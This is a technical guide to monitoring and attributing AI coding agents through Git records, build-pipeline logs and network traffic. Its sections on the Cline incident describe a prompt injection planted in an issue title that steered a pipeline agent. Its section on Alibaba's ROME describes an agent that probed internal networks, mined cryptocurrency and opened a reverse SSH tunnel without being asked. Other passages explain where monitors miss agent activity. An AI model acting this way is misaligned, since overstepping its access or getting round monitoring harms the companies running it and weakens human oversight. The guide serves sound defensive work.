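Git records can omit an agent's involvement even when nobody is hiding it. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote a machine-checked mathematical proof. Their sessions generated all 2,778 commits in the repository, but Git attributes 2,314 of them to people. Of those, 324 name an agent as co-author, and the other 1,990 (72% of all commits) contain no sign of an agent. The early sessions ran in developers' terminals and used the Git credentials already on the machine. The team set up agent accounts and co-author lines only later.

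An agent that uses an employee's login also gets that employee's permissions. With Marta's login, for example, it can push to any branch she can push to and approve any change she can approve.

The audit log may partly distinguish the agent's actions from Marta's afterwards. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields that identify the token behind an event, the token's permissions and the program that sent the request. If the agent used its own token, its entries will differ from those Marta caused through her browser. A team should check in advance that its log entries for pushes and merges contain these fields.

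Giving the agent its own account helps most. Pushes, pull requests and merges then appear under the agent's name, and the company can deny the agent the right to approve changes, or suspend it without locking Marta out. Each agent account needs a recorded owner, since one account shared by a whole department would bring back the original problem. The agent also has to run where it can't read Marta's keys, such as in a container or under another operating-system account. Otherwise it can still act as Marta whenever its own permissions fall short.

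A short-lived token limits the damage if it is leaked or misused, because it soon stops working. If the company issues a new token for each session, the token's ID in the audit log also shows which session an entry belongs to. But an agent using a token created from Marta's account still acts as Marta. The commit doesn't contain the token's ID, so once the audit log is deleted, the company can't link the commit to a session unless it exported the log first.

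If an agent has its own key, signed commits prevent outsiders from using its name. If it shares a person's login, signing can make attribution worse. For example, if Marta's machine signs commits automatically, it will sign the agent's commits with her key, and GitHub will show them as verified. Signatures also don't show who approved or merged a change. When a company connects an agent as a GitHub App, GitHub verifies the signature only if the request comes from the app and contains no custom author. The company therefore can't list Marta as the author of the app's commits if it wants them verified.

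A company should start by giving agents separate accounts, then issue a token per session and let each agent sign with its own key. Where agents still work under developers' logins, two weaker measures help. GitHub lets Enterprise Cloud customers require a fresh login or a second factor before high-impact actions, so an agent without access to the second factor can't complete them alone. A company can also require every commit message to state whether an agent took part, as Horikawa and colleagues suggest for open-source projects. An automated check can reject messages without this statement but can't verify that it's true.

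### Rules for reviewing agent changes

Once agents have their own accounts, the security team can write rules that send certain changes to a person for review. Each rule will also catch harmless changes, and it helps to know in advance what those changes look like.

| Send for review when | Fields to compare | Harmless trigger to expect |
|---|---|---|
| An agent edits a build definition | Account or author, changed files | Marta asked it to update the version of a test tool |
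| An agent approves its own change, or the person who started the session is the only approver | "user" on the agent's pull request, approving account | A two-person team in which the other developer is on holiday |
| An agent edits the instructions or definitions that agents read | Account or author, changed files | A web framework's development server has added its usual block to AGENTS.md |
| A commit names Copilot as author but has no valid signature or session link | Author, signature status, message | Someone used "Rebase and Merge", or the commit predates April 2026 |
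| An agent's token appears with an unfamiliar program | Token ID, "user_agent" | An update changed the name that the harness sends |

The approval rule should apply only to approvals that count towards a merge, because comments from AI reviewers are routine. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* attributes reviews to 12 different agents, including Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, which also write code. Teams have to decide whether a second session of the product that wrote the code counts as an independent reviewer. For changes to a payment system it shouldn't, because both sessions may make the same mistake.

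Blocking edits to agent definitions may be simpler than reviewing them. GitHub offers a ready-made rule that does this for the files where a company defines its custom Copilot agents. The rule doesn't cover AGENTS.md, which would need a separate one.

The rules on build definitions and instruction files fail if the agent uses Marta's login. A company can avoid this by requiring a second person to review every change to those files, whoever made it. That will delay some routine edits by developers, but these files change less often than ordinary code, and a bad edit to a build definition can run commands as soon as the pipeline starts.

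## Monitoring agents in build pipelines

Build pipelines run the same steps many times a day, so it is much easier to tell what is normal for a build job than for a developer's laptop. Pipelines also hold some of a company's most valuable credentials, such as the keys for publishing its software. An agent can affect a pipeline from outside by submitting code, or it can run inside the pipeline.

### How a job starts and what it receives

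In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a file in the repository defines which events start a job and which steps the job runs. The event may be a push, a new pull request, a new issue or a set time of day. When the event occurs, GitHub assigns the job to a runner, which runs the steps in order. A step is either a command or an "action", a ready-made component that the runner usually downloads from someone else's repository.

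The job uses a short-lived token that GitHub creates for it, not Marta's login. GitHub warns that any action in the job can use this token. The pipeline file can limit the token's permissions. If it doesn't, the token gets the repository's default permissions, which in older repositories include write access, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

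A job may also need secrets, the passwords and keys that administrators store with the pipeline service. It normally receives only the secrets named in its definition. But the security vendor BoostSecurity points out that if the definition works out a secret's name during the run, all of the repository's and organisation's secrets end up in the job's memory. Administrators can require a person to approve a job before it receives a sensitive secret. For cloud services, they can replace stored keys with tokens that expire when the run ends.

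### Job logs, run history and the record of secrets

The job log contains the commands and their printed output, and the run history lists each run's event, commit, account and result. For companies on GitHub's Enterprise plan, the audit log also lists the secrets provided to each job. When GitHub (2021) announced this entry, it was available only through the API. The same update added entries for repeated or deleted runs.

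The list shows which secrets a job could use, not whether it used them, but it is still worth watching for changes. If the job that tests Marta's invoice fix has always received one database password and now also receives the package-publishing key, someone has probably changed the job's definition.

Job logs can leak secrets. According to GitHub, the runner blanks out only the secrets that the job used and the runner can access. It can also miss a secret that a program encoded before printing it.

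### Agents that start jobs and agents inside them

When Marta's agent pushes a commit or opens a pull request, it starts a job, which the run history lists under her account. The agent stays on her machine while the runner carries out fixed steps. Those steps execute code the agent has just written, including tests, so the agent's work can cause an unusual network connection from a runner even though no agent is running there. To trace the connection, an analyst has to go back from the run to the commit.

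A build job runs an agent when one of its steps launches a harness on the runner, for example to sort new issues or review pull requests. The model then chooses commands, which can use the job's token. The run history usually shows the account that triggered the job, which may belong to a stranger who opened an issue, but the person responsible is whoever maintains the pipeline file. A team can find these agents by searching pipeline files for the names of known harnesses. For each agent, the team should note who can start the job, what the token permits, which secrets the job receives and which tools the agent may use.

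*Security Architecture*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a design for agents in build pipelines. The agent's tools run in containers that can reach only permitted domains, and a separate check examines the agent's output before anything is written to GitHub. The check receives the proposed code change and the prompt, so a company that kept those files would also have the agent's instruction, which is missing from most pipeline records.

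### Comparing a job with its earlier runs

A test job lasts minutes and does nearly the same thing each time, often on a fresh machine, so an unfamiliar program or network host is a sign that something has changed. A new host is a weaker sign on a developer's laptop, which contacts new hosts all day as its owner reads documentation and tries out tools.

To make this comparison, a team needs process and connection records from the runner. StepSecurity sells a monitor, Harden-Runner, that collects these records and links each outbound connection to the step that made it. According to StepSecurity's *Baseline*, the product keeps each destination's host and port, the first and last contact, the number of calls, and links to the runs that made them.

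Suppose the job that tests Marta's invoice service has run twenty times. These are the destinations it contacted, followed by those of run 21:

| Destination | Earlier runs that contacted it | Run 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-control service | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Public package registry | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Company package store | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Download site for a test browser | 4 of 20 | No |
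| files.pdfmaker.example | 0 of 20 | Yes |

Run 21 tested a pull request in which Marta's agent updated the library that produces PDF invoices. The process record shows that the package installer started a script from the library, and that the script contacted the new host. The new version may download its fonts during installation, or an attacker may have taken over the library and be using the script to send themselves the job's secrets. In either case, the pattern is that an install script contacts one new host straight after an update.

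The update explains why the host is new but doesn't show that the host is safe, since malicious versions of libraries also arrive as updates. An analyst should compare the code of the two versions and find out whether the library's makers own the host. If nothing in the repository had changed since run 20, the analyst would look for a change elsewhere, such as in an action that the job downloads on every run.

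Twenty runs are also too few for a reliable comparison. A harmless host that the job contacts in 5% of its runs has a 36% chance of being absent from all twenty (0.95²⁰), and would then look new the next time the job contacted it. After a hundred runs the chance is 0.6%. By default, StepSecurity calls a job's baseline stable after 100 runs without a change and unstable if it changed in the last 50. According to StepSecurity's *Detections*, the monitor raises no alert about an unusual host until the baseline is stable. A job that runs once a day would need more than three months to reach a stable baseline, though customers can choose to count days instead of runs.

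Comparing records across customers can also help. *Harden-Runner Detects Anomalous Traffic to api.ipify.org Across Multiple Customers* (Kurmi, 2024) describes a host that began to appear in several companies' jobs on 8 November 2024. When unrelated companies see the same new host at the same time, the likely cause is a component they share, which may or may not be malicious.

The comparison works much less well for a job that runs an agent. The agent chooses different commands for each issue, and if it is allowed to open web pages, it can contact a new host in almost every run. Such a job may never have a stable baseline and so never raise this alert. It is better to run the agent in its own job, with an allow list of hosts, so that the other jobs stay predictable.

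### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

The best-documented success of this kind of monitoring involved no AI agent, so it shows only what runner records can reveal. On 14 March 2025 an attacker tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files changed in a pull request. More than 23,000 repositories used it, and most referred to it by a version tag such as "v35". The attacker pointed the tags at malicious code, so affected pipelines ran that code even though nothing in their own repositories had changed. The code read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job log, encoded so that GitHub didn't blank them out.

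A connection to gist.githubusercontent.com, a GitHub domain for shared code snippets, exposed the attack. The malicious code downloaded a script from there. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), StepSecurity's account of the incident, reports that the monitor flagged the host as unexpected. *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* (Kurmi, 2025) adds that the host had not appeared in thousands of earlier runs. StepSecurity has an interest in the story, but the malicious code contains the address, and the advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also credits the alert on this connection with exposing the attack. An allow list that admitted every GitHub domain would have let the connection through.

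It is harder to establish how quickly StepSecurity detected the attack. Sharma says it started at about 16:00 UTC and was confirmed at 17:00. But Unit 42 says the tags were replaced at 16:57, and Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, gives 16:57:45. StepSecurity is unlikely to have confirmed the attack in under three minutes, so its times are probably rounded. By 20:00 it had found public repositories leaking secrets, so it detected the attack within about three hours of the tags being replaced. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 the next day, 21 hours after the tags were replaced.

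StepSecurity's account doesn't mention an alert for the attacker's earlier steps. According to Unit 42, someone tampered with another action, reviewdog/action-setup, for nearly two hours on 11 March. One of tj-actions' pipelines depended on that action, and the tampering gave the attacker access to tj-actions. StepSecurity reported the reviewdog compromise only on 18 March, after Adnan Khan, an outside researcher, had pointed to it.

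Other records were useful mainly after the alert. Projects could see in their job logs which of their secrets had leaked, and Esler circulated a tool for finding affected projects. The commit history was misleading, because the malicious commit carried the name of Renovate, a bot that updates libraries. The audit log was no help to projects on GitHub's free plan, where it doesn't record changes to tags.

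StepSecurity now also alerts when another program reads the memory of the runner process that holds the secrets. It expects very few false alerts because ordinary jobs have no reason to read that memory. This is plausible, but StepSecurity doesn't publish a false alert rate.

### The Cline incident of 2026

An attacker misled an agent in a pipeline run by the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, the developers added a job that ran Claude Code on every new issue in Cline's repository. According to Cline's own report, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have the agent carry them out.

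The job's token could only read the repository and write to issues. But the job shared a cache (files kept for later runs) with the nightly job that published releases. An attacker who tampered with the cache could run code in the nightly job and steal its publishing keys. Someone who reviewed only the token's permissions would have thought the agent fairly harmless.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes finding the weakness and reporting it to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not answer until he published it on 9 February, then removed the job within about half an hour. By then someone else had probably exploited the weakness. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that on 28 January an account called "glthub-actions", easily mistaken for GitHub's own "github-actions", had opened an issue with instructions in its title. On 17 February an unknown person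 used a stolen key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines without their consent.

| Record | What it held | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | The instructions, for about five minutes; then the title "user error"; later nothing, because the issue was deleted | Bargury, about three weeks later, in a public archive of GitHub events |
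| Run history and job logs | Failed nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February, with a clean-up step that printed nothing | Khan, by 9 February |
| Package registry | A version that no release job had published | Cline corrected it after about eight hours; Rizwan doesn't say who noticed |

The first two discoveries came from outsiders, and Khan was looking because he already knew about the weakness. Bargury used an AI tool for his investigation, but anyone can check the times against the public archive. Bargury is highly confident that the issue led to the theft of the key, while Khan, writing before the unauthorised release, said it was unclear how the attacker got in. Rizwan explains how the attack could work but does not tie the theft to a particular run.

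The log of the agent's own job might have settled the question. When Khan reproduced the first stage in a copy of the repository, the log contained the agent's tool call, including the command. But he had turned on debug logging for the job, so the ordinary log may have been less detailed. The record of which secrets each job received would have helped little, because the agent's job directly received only the key for its model provider, and the nightly job received the publishing keys as it did every night.

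Cline also misread a warning. On 9 February it tried to replace its publishing keys but deleted the wrong one, and the registry's management page showed no active keys. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen keys still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. Cline now tests whether an old key fails instead of relying on the page.

The unauthorised release would have been the easiest part to detect. Cline later checked its releases against source-code tags, commits and pipeline runs. A company could automate this check and raise an alert whenever a version appears in the registry without a matching release job. Cline's new releases make the check simple because they include a signed statement that names the commit and run. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there was also evidence on users' machines, where Microsoft saw a small but noticeable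 rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

### Missing processes, deleted runners and shared tokens

A job log doesn't list every program that a command starts. One command to install libraries can launch dozens of scripts, and many of them print nothing. For an agent, the log may show only the step that started the harness and a summary at the end, even if the agent ran forty commands in between. Only process records from the runner, or the agent's trajectory, would show those commands.

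A rented runner usually disappears when the job ends, along with its files, memory and local logs, so the monitor has to send its records elsewhere while the job is running. StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner* argues that ordinary security tools struggle with such short-lived machines. The difficulty is real, though StepSecurity sells a product to address it. A team that operates its own runners can install its usual endpoint software on them. On both rented and self-operated runners, a job with administrator rights may be able to disable the monitor, and StepSecurity has a separate alert for tampering.

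An attacker may also delete evidence by removing a run, its branch or the pipeline file soon after stealing secrets. StepSecurity therefore raises its confidence in an alert about stolen secrets when one of these disappears shortly after the run. A team that exports the audit log can look for deleted runs itself.

When steps in a build job share a token, it is hard to tell which step did something. Suppose a job tests the code, asks an agent to summarise the failures and then posts a comment. If the comment contains a password, GitHub's records attribute it to the job's token, which all three steps could use. GitHub can record individual API requests with a fingerprint of the token, but only if the company switches this on and streams the audit log to another system. Even then, the fingerprint doesn't identify the step. A connection record from the runner may identify the step, but it shows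 only that the step contacted api.github.com. StepSecurity's paid tier adds some of the missing detail by recording the method and path of each web request.

Splitting the work into two jobs is simpler. The agent can run in one job with a read-only token, and a second job without a model can check the agent's output and post the comment. Any attempt to change something with the read-only token is then a good reason for an alert.

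## Reading network traffic

Firewalls, DNS servers and web proxies store their logs on different machines from the ones where agents run, so an agent that disables the monitor on a company's own runner still leaves network records.

### From byte counts to full text

Network records range from a count of bytes to the full text of an agent's requests. The more a record reveals, the more it usually costs to collect. Marta's bug-fix session might appear in them like this:

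| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Flow record | 10:02 to 10:19, 10.4.7.22 to 203.0.113.10, port 443, 16 MB sent, 1 MB received |
| Name lookup | 10:02, 10.4.7.22 asked for api.modelprovider.example, answer 203.0.113.10 |
| Encrypted handshake | Server name api.modelprovider.example, client fingerprint of a JavaScript runtime |
| Proxy log | User marta, api.modelprovider.example, port 443, allowed, 16 MB sent |
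| Decrypted request | Harness name and version, and the text "The invoice export drops the last line when the total is negative" |

A flow record describes one connection: the two addresses and ports, the protocol, the start and end times, and the bytes and packets sent in each direction. It often doesn't show whose server the machine contacted, because content-delivery networks serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. Some providers are easier to recognise. For example, *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists address ranges that Anthropic uses only for its API, so a flow record alone can show that a machine contacted that API. Most business routers and firewalls can produce flow records, which are small enough to keep for months. Collecting them doesn't interfere with any program and reveals little about employees beyond when and how much they used the network.

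A DNS log adds the name that a machine looked up. The name can distinguish a provider's API, which agents use, from its chat website. But machines cache the answer for a while, so one lookup may precede hundreds of requests, and the log doesn't show how active an agent was. A list of providers' domain names also misses agents that reach their models through aggregators, which resell many companies' models, or through relays, which pass requests on under an arbitrary domain name. According to Canale and Soulis, a developer can usually switch between these routes by changing one setting. DNS logs are cheap, but they list the sites that each employee's machine looks up, including private ones. They are complete only if the company blocks outside DNS services, which can break programs that have one built in.

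Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. Before any encrypted data flows, the program opening the connection sends a greeting, the Client Hello, which normally contains the server's name in readable form and the encryption options the program supports. Monitoring tools condense these options into a fingerprint, such as JA3 or JA4. The fingerprint reflects the software library that opened the connection, so it can distinguish Marta's agent from her browser but may not distinguish it from her other JavaScript tools. Reading the Client Hello doesn't disrupt connections, but it requires a sensor that inspects packets, and someone has to update the list of fingerprints when libraries change.

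A web proxy makes connections on behalf of the company's machines. Its log records the host name, time, data volume and whether the proxy allowed the connection, plus the user's account if the proxy requires a login. Some products match these logs against a catalogue of online services. Microsoft's lists more than 31,000, but as Canale and Soulis point out, services missing from the catalogue go unrecognised. A proxy takes more work to run than logging because all web traffic has to pass through it. Command-line tools that ignore the computer's proxy settings will fail if the firewall blocks direct connections and bypass the proxy otherwise. Laptops outside the office need additional software to send their traffic through it.

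To read the content, the proxy presents the program with a certificate signed by the company, decrypts the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. Decrypting an agent's traffic can reveal almost the whole trajectory, including Marta's instruction, which the other network records lack.

Decryption is also the most burdensome option. If 500 developers each ran ten sessions a day like Marta's, the requests alone would come to 80 GB a day. The stored text would include passwords, customer data and employees' private messages, so companies commonly exempt banking and health sites from decryption. Some countries require an employer to inform or consult staff first. Programs that accept only their maker's certificate will fail to connect. Others keep their own list of trusted certificates and fail until someone adds the company's. A developer in a hurry may get around this by turning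 certificate checks off, which makes the machine less safe than it was without decryption.

A company that mainly wants to see its agents' instructions does not need to decrypt all its network traffic. It can configure the agents to send model requests through its own gateway, which records them and forwards them to the provider. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers on how they trained an agent model called ROME, describes such a component, though its purpose was to keep training consistent with later use. It intercepts every model request from the agent's sandbox, and each request already contains the conversation so far. Employees' other traffic does not pass through a gateway of this kind. The gateway misses requests from any agent that a user has reconfigured to contact the provider directly, unless the firewall blocks direct connections to model providers.

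### Encrypted server names

A newer extension of TLS, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides the server's name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies the extension and became a proposed internet standard in March. The program obtains a public key for the site through DNS, encrypts the real greeting with it, and places the result inside an outer greeting with a harmless name. In *Living with ECH* (2025), the security vendor Corrata reports that every outer greeting it observed contained the same name, cloudflare-ech.com. A sensor that reads handshakes would record that name for all of these sites.

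Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million active ECH deployments, 99.99% of them controlled by Cloudflare. About one in five Firefox installations starts an ECH handshake on a given day. But an ECH field in a greeting doesn't prove that the name is hidden. According to HPI's *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), a presentation of the same research, programs also send ECH fields filled with random data so that network equipment doesn't come to depend on their absence.

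Agents that work in a browser are likely to be affected first. A command-line agent needs a library that supports ECH, and the widely used OpenSSL added support only in version 4.0, released in April (OpenSSL, 2026). A program has to adopt that version and turn ECH on. Server names are therefore probably still readable in most command-line agents' connections, though a team should check the agents it uses.

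ECH also leaves the name visible in other records. Because the key arrives through DNS, the protection depends on the program using a private DNS service. If a company's machines can use only the company's DNS server, that server's log still contains the name, and the company can remove the keys from the answers so that programs fall back to an ordinary handshake. A program configured to use a proxy tells the proxy which host it wants, whether or not the later handshake is encrypted. ECH mainly affects companies that rely on passive sensors and let their machines use any DNS service.

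### Inference from packet sizes and timing

Encryption hides the text of a model's answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many services send the answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption adds a constant length to each piece, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the words.

*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether packet sizes and the gaps between packets are enough to reveal the topic of a question. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 versions of the question and put each to 28 models 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two sets apart, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall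 curve, which summarises precision across all alert thresholds and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier scored at least 97.1% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%.

The collected data contained almost as many questions about money laundering as about everything else, but an eavesdropper would find very few. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to one money-laundering question per 10,000 others. For 17 models, they calculated that a classifier that finds a fifth of the money-laundering questions would have 100% precision. They caution that these figures are extrapolated and should be interpreted conservatively.

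The precision figures are extrapolated far beyond the size of the test. When the classifier has to find half of the target questions, precision for several models drops to 10.5%, which is what one false alert in about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce. A result of 100% therefore probably means that a test of that size produced no false alerts. A classifier that wrongly flags one question in 2,340 would raise no false alerts in such a test more than a third of the time. In traffic with a million unrelated questions and 100 about money laundering, that classifier would find 20 of the 100 and raise about 427 false alerts, a precision of 4.5%.

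Several providers have since made the inference harder. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of an answer. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or didn't reply. All the test data predates these fixes. In a separate test on Microsoft's GPT-4o-mini service, random padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that the remaining risk is probably no longer practical. Their projections support this, since the same service scored 93.4% in the main test and the projected precision there was only 2.3% for a classifier that finds a tenth of the target questions.

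Sending several words at once also helps, but not reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the classifier's precision was below 1% at every level tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 at a time, and the classifier could still find 5% of the target questions with a projected precision of 100%. Adding dummy packets is another option, but it increases traffic to two to three times the original amount.

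Whisper Leak covered single questions to chat models, while *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covered agents. The researchers recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 hosted agents, and counted packets and bytes in short time slices. Different tasks produced different patterns. Generating an image, for example, began with a short text, followed by a pause and a large transfer. A neural network identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866 when all the agents in the test were also in the training data. When the test included agents missing from the training data, the median score stayed above 0.80. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, which probably made the agents easier to tell apart than in everyday use.

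A company would have this traffic if Marta used an agent in a vendor's cloud, but it differs from the traffic between a harness on her machine and a model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the harness case. The researchers recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. They identified the type of task from the agents' encrypted model requests with an accuracy of up to 90.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They could also identify which of ten models had answered an ordinary question, with an average accuracy of 97.7% per model.

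These results are from favourable conditions. The researchers hosted the models themselves, every agent used the same small model, and the classifier only had to choose among tasks it had seen before. Each recording had also been trimmed to a single run. A company's traffic contains overlapping sessions, unfamiliar tasks and programs that aren't agents, and the study doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on such traffic.

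For most security teams, a DNS or proxy log is more useful than traffic analysis. The log identifies the provider directly, whereas traffic analysis requires packet capture and a classifier that needs retraining whenever agents or providers change. The classifier gives only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or account. Traffic analysis also doesn't necessarily protect privacy better than decryption. Zhang and colleagues used it to guess people's occupations from the mix of agents they used. In a study with 49 real users, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

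### Why volume limits miss a stolen key

A simpler method, raising an alert when an agent uploads too much, works badly for small secrets because many harnesses resend the whole conversation with every request. If the conversation averages 400 KB over a 40-turn session, the harness uploads 16 MB. A 3 KB private key added to one request would make up about 0.02% of that total. One extra turn adds 400 KB, more than 130 times the size of the key, so ordinary variation between sessions would also trigger any limit strict enough to catch the key.

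Even a key that stays in the conversation is hard to notice in network traffic. If the agent reads it on turn 10, the harness resends it with each of the remaining 30 requests, which adds 90 KB, or about 0.6%, to the traffic. The provider receives the key 30 times, although the agent may only have opened the wrong file.

Other harnesses leave the conversation on the provider's server and send only what is new, with a reference to the rest. If that averages 5 KB per turn, the same session uploads 200 KB. The key is 1.5% of that total, but still smaller than a single turn. An upload limit based on this kind of harness would flag every session of a harness that resends the whole conversation. An update that changes how a harness stores conversations would also look like a sudden change in the agent's behaviour.

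Volume limits are still useful against bulk copying. A 500 MB archive of source code would stand out against either harness's traffic. The destination is more useful for finding a stolen key. Even three kilobytes deserve attention if they go to a server the agent has never contacted.

### The ROME firewall alerts

Alibaba's researchers discovered an agent's unrequested activity through network security records. The agent, ROME, was practising tasks in training by calling tools and running code in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* reports that the first sign was a burst of policy violations from the training servers, flagged by Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall. The violations included attempts to probe or reach internal network resources, and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

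The researchers first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a mistake in the egress rules or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular times over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that caused the traffic. Its task instructions didn't include these steps, and it didn't need them to complete the tasks.

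The agent also mined cryptocurrency on the training servers' graphics processors and opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network makes the connection, and someone outside can then use it to get in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this. The paper doesn't say that the firewall flagged the tunnel, so only the probing and the mining-like traffic count as firewall detections.

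The account contains no dates, alert counts or log extracts, so readers can't check the sequence of events or judge how many harmless alerts the team also received. It is still a convincing example, because the firewall's record revealed a problem but led the team to the wrong explanation. Without the logs of the agent's tool calls, they might have kept looking for an intruder. Detection was also easier than it would be in an office, because a training server has little reason to scan the internal network, while a developer's machine may run network tests as part of normal work.

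### Permitted services, local models and shared addresses

Network records are weakest when an agent misuses a service it is allowed to use. Marta's agent has to reach the source-control service to push its fix. If it pushed the company's code to a public repository under another account, the flow, DNS and handshake records would show the same host as for the legitimate push. An agent with a stranger's API key could likewise upload files to the stranger's account at a model provider. Decrypting the traffic can reveal the account or repository. Some services also let a company's proxy add a header that restricts logins to the company's own accounts, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add it.

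Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio serve a model on a port of the local machine, so the harness's requests to it never reach the firewall. A download of several gigabytes from Ollama's registry or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, can be a clue that someone is running a local model. Canale and Soulis treat Hugging Face as a weak clue because people also use it for other purposes. The agent's tools still produce traffic when they fetch a library or push a commit. If the model runs on another server inside the company, only flow records from the internal network will show requests to it.

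Address sharing can hide which machine made a connection. Routers commonly replace the internal addresses of many machines with one public address, so a log collected outside the router may show a single address for 200 laptops. Containers on one server often share its address too. Internal addresses also change, so the one Marta's machine had at 10:19 may belong to a colleague's machine by the afternoon. A team can solve much of this by collecting logs before the router translates the addresses and keeping records of which machine had each address and when.

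### Allow lists and logs that name the program

An allow list makes network records much easier to read. Suppose Marta's agent runs in a container that is allowed to contact only the model provider, the source-control service, the public package registry and the company's package store. A proxy blocks and logs everything else. In an ordinary session the log of blocked connections would be empty or nearly empty, so an analyst could read every entry. If the container has its own address, the analyst can also tell that each entry came from the agent and not from Marta's browser.

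The list should use domain names, since a permitted IP address on a content-delivery network may also serve thousands of other sites. A company can start by only reporting connections to destinations that aren't on the list, then add the ones agents need before it begins to block. Agents will still make some harmless attempts to reach unlisted sites, such as a library's documentation. Agents that do research on the open web can't work with such a short list. It is better to keep them away from secrets, because it is hard to tell from their destinations whether something is wrong.

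An enforced list would probably have stopped ROME's tunnel, since an unfamiliar outside address wouldn't be on it. The list wouldn't stop the agent from pushing code to the wrong account on a permitted service. To prevent that, the company has to limit the agent's credentials or inspect its requests.

Allow lists work best for agents that the company has set up itself. For other agents, it helps to record connections on the machine, where the log can include the program that made them. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon records program starts, network connections and, if the company turns this on, DNS lookups, along with the program responsible for each. On Linux, monitoring tools can collect similar records with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. An analyst can then tell whether Marta's browser or her agent contacted the model provider, even if 200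 machines share an address.

Canale and Soulis suggest using these records to raise an alert when a program looks up a model provider and then starts a shell. They didn't test this rule on continuous logs, but they tested the same idea in Agent Detector, their tool for periodically scanning Windows machines. The test included 12 artificial agents and copies that behaved identically but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules that used only the programs' structure and the presence of connections flagged every copy. Agent Detector, which also checked which service each program contacted, flagged none of the copies and found every agent in most of the five rounds. Canale and Soulis ran everything on one workstation and say the test is too small to rank detectors.

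Most of the tool's failures came from scanning at intervals. When a provider used a shared content-delivery network, the tool could identify it only while the DNS lookup was still in the Windows cache, where it stayed for one to five minutes. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran on and off. Continuous logs would avoid both problems, but security teams would have to collect and store them for every machine.

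Even continuous logs can leave out the agent's name. A home-made agent written in Python appears as python.exe, like any other Python script. An agent that edits files or sends web requests from within its own process never starts a shell, so the suggested rule would miss it. The rule would also flag a developer's script that asks a model to summarise test results and then runs a fixed command, although the model doesn't control what the script does.

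## Linking separate records into one account of a session

The log of program starts on Marta's machine shows that her agent ran Git, but an analyst needs the build pipeline's run history to see what the pipeline later did with the commit. That history doesn't identify the program that made the commit. To follow a session from its instruction to its effects, the analyst has to find a value that two records share, called a joining key, use it to get to the next record, and repeat this until the chain is complete.

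### From an unlisted host back to an instruction

In the earlier build example, Marta's agent updated the library that produces PDF invoices, and run 21 of the test job then contacted files.pdfmaker.example. Suppose that this host isn't on the company's allow list. The records of that afternoon might contain these entries:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program starts, Marta's machine | 14:02:08, process 4120, account marta, coding agent |
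| Harness events | 14:02:31, session 5c1e, process 4120, "Update the PDF library in the invoice service" |
| Program starts, Marta's machine | 14:09:40, process 4391, parent 4120, git push |
| Connections, Marta's machine | 14:09:41, process 4391, 10.4.7.22 port 51544 to 198.51.100.20 port 443 |
| Firewall | 14:09:41, 10.4.7.22 port 51544, public address 192.0.2.8, to 198.51.100.20 port 443 |
| Source-control service | 14:09:42, account marta, address 192.0.2.8, push of commit 8d41f0c |
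| Pipeline run history | 14:10:05, run 21, job 7731, commit 8d41f0c |
| Connections, runner | 14:11:17, job 7731, library install script to files.pdfmaker.example port 443 |

The table leaves out intermediate processes, such as the shell in which the agent ran Git.

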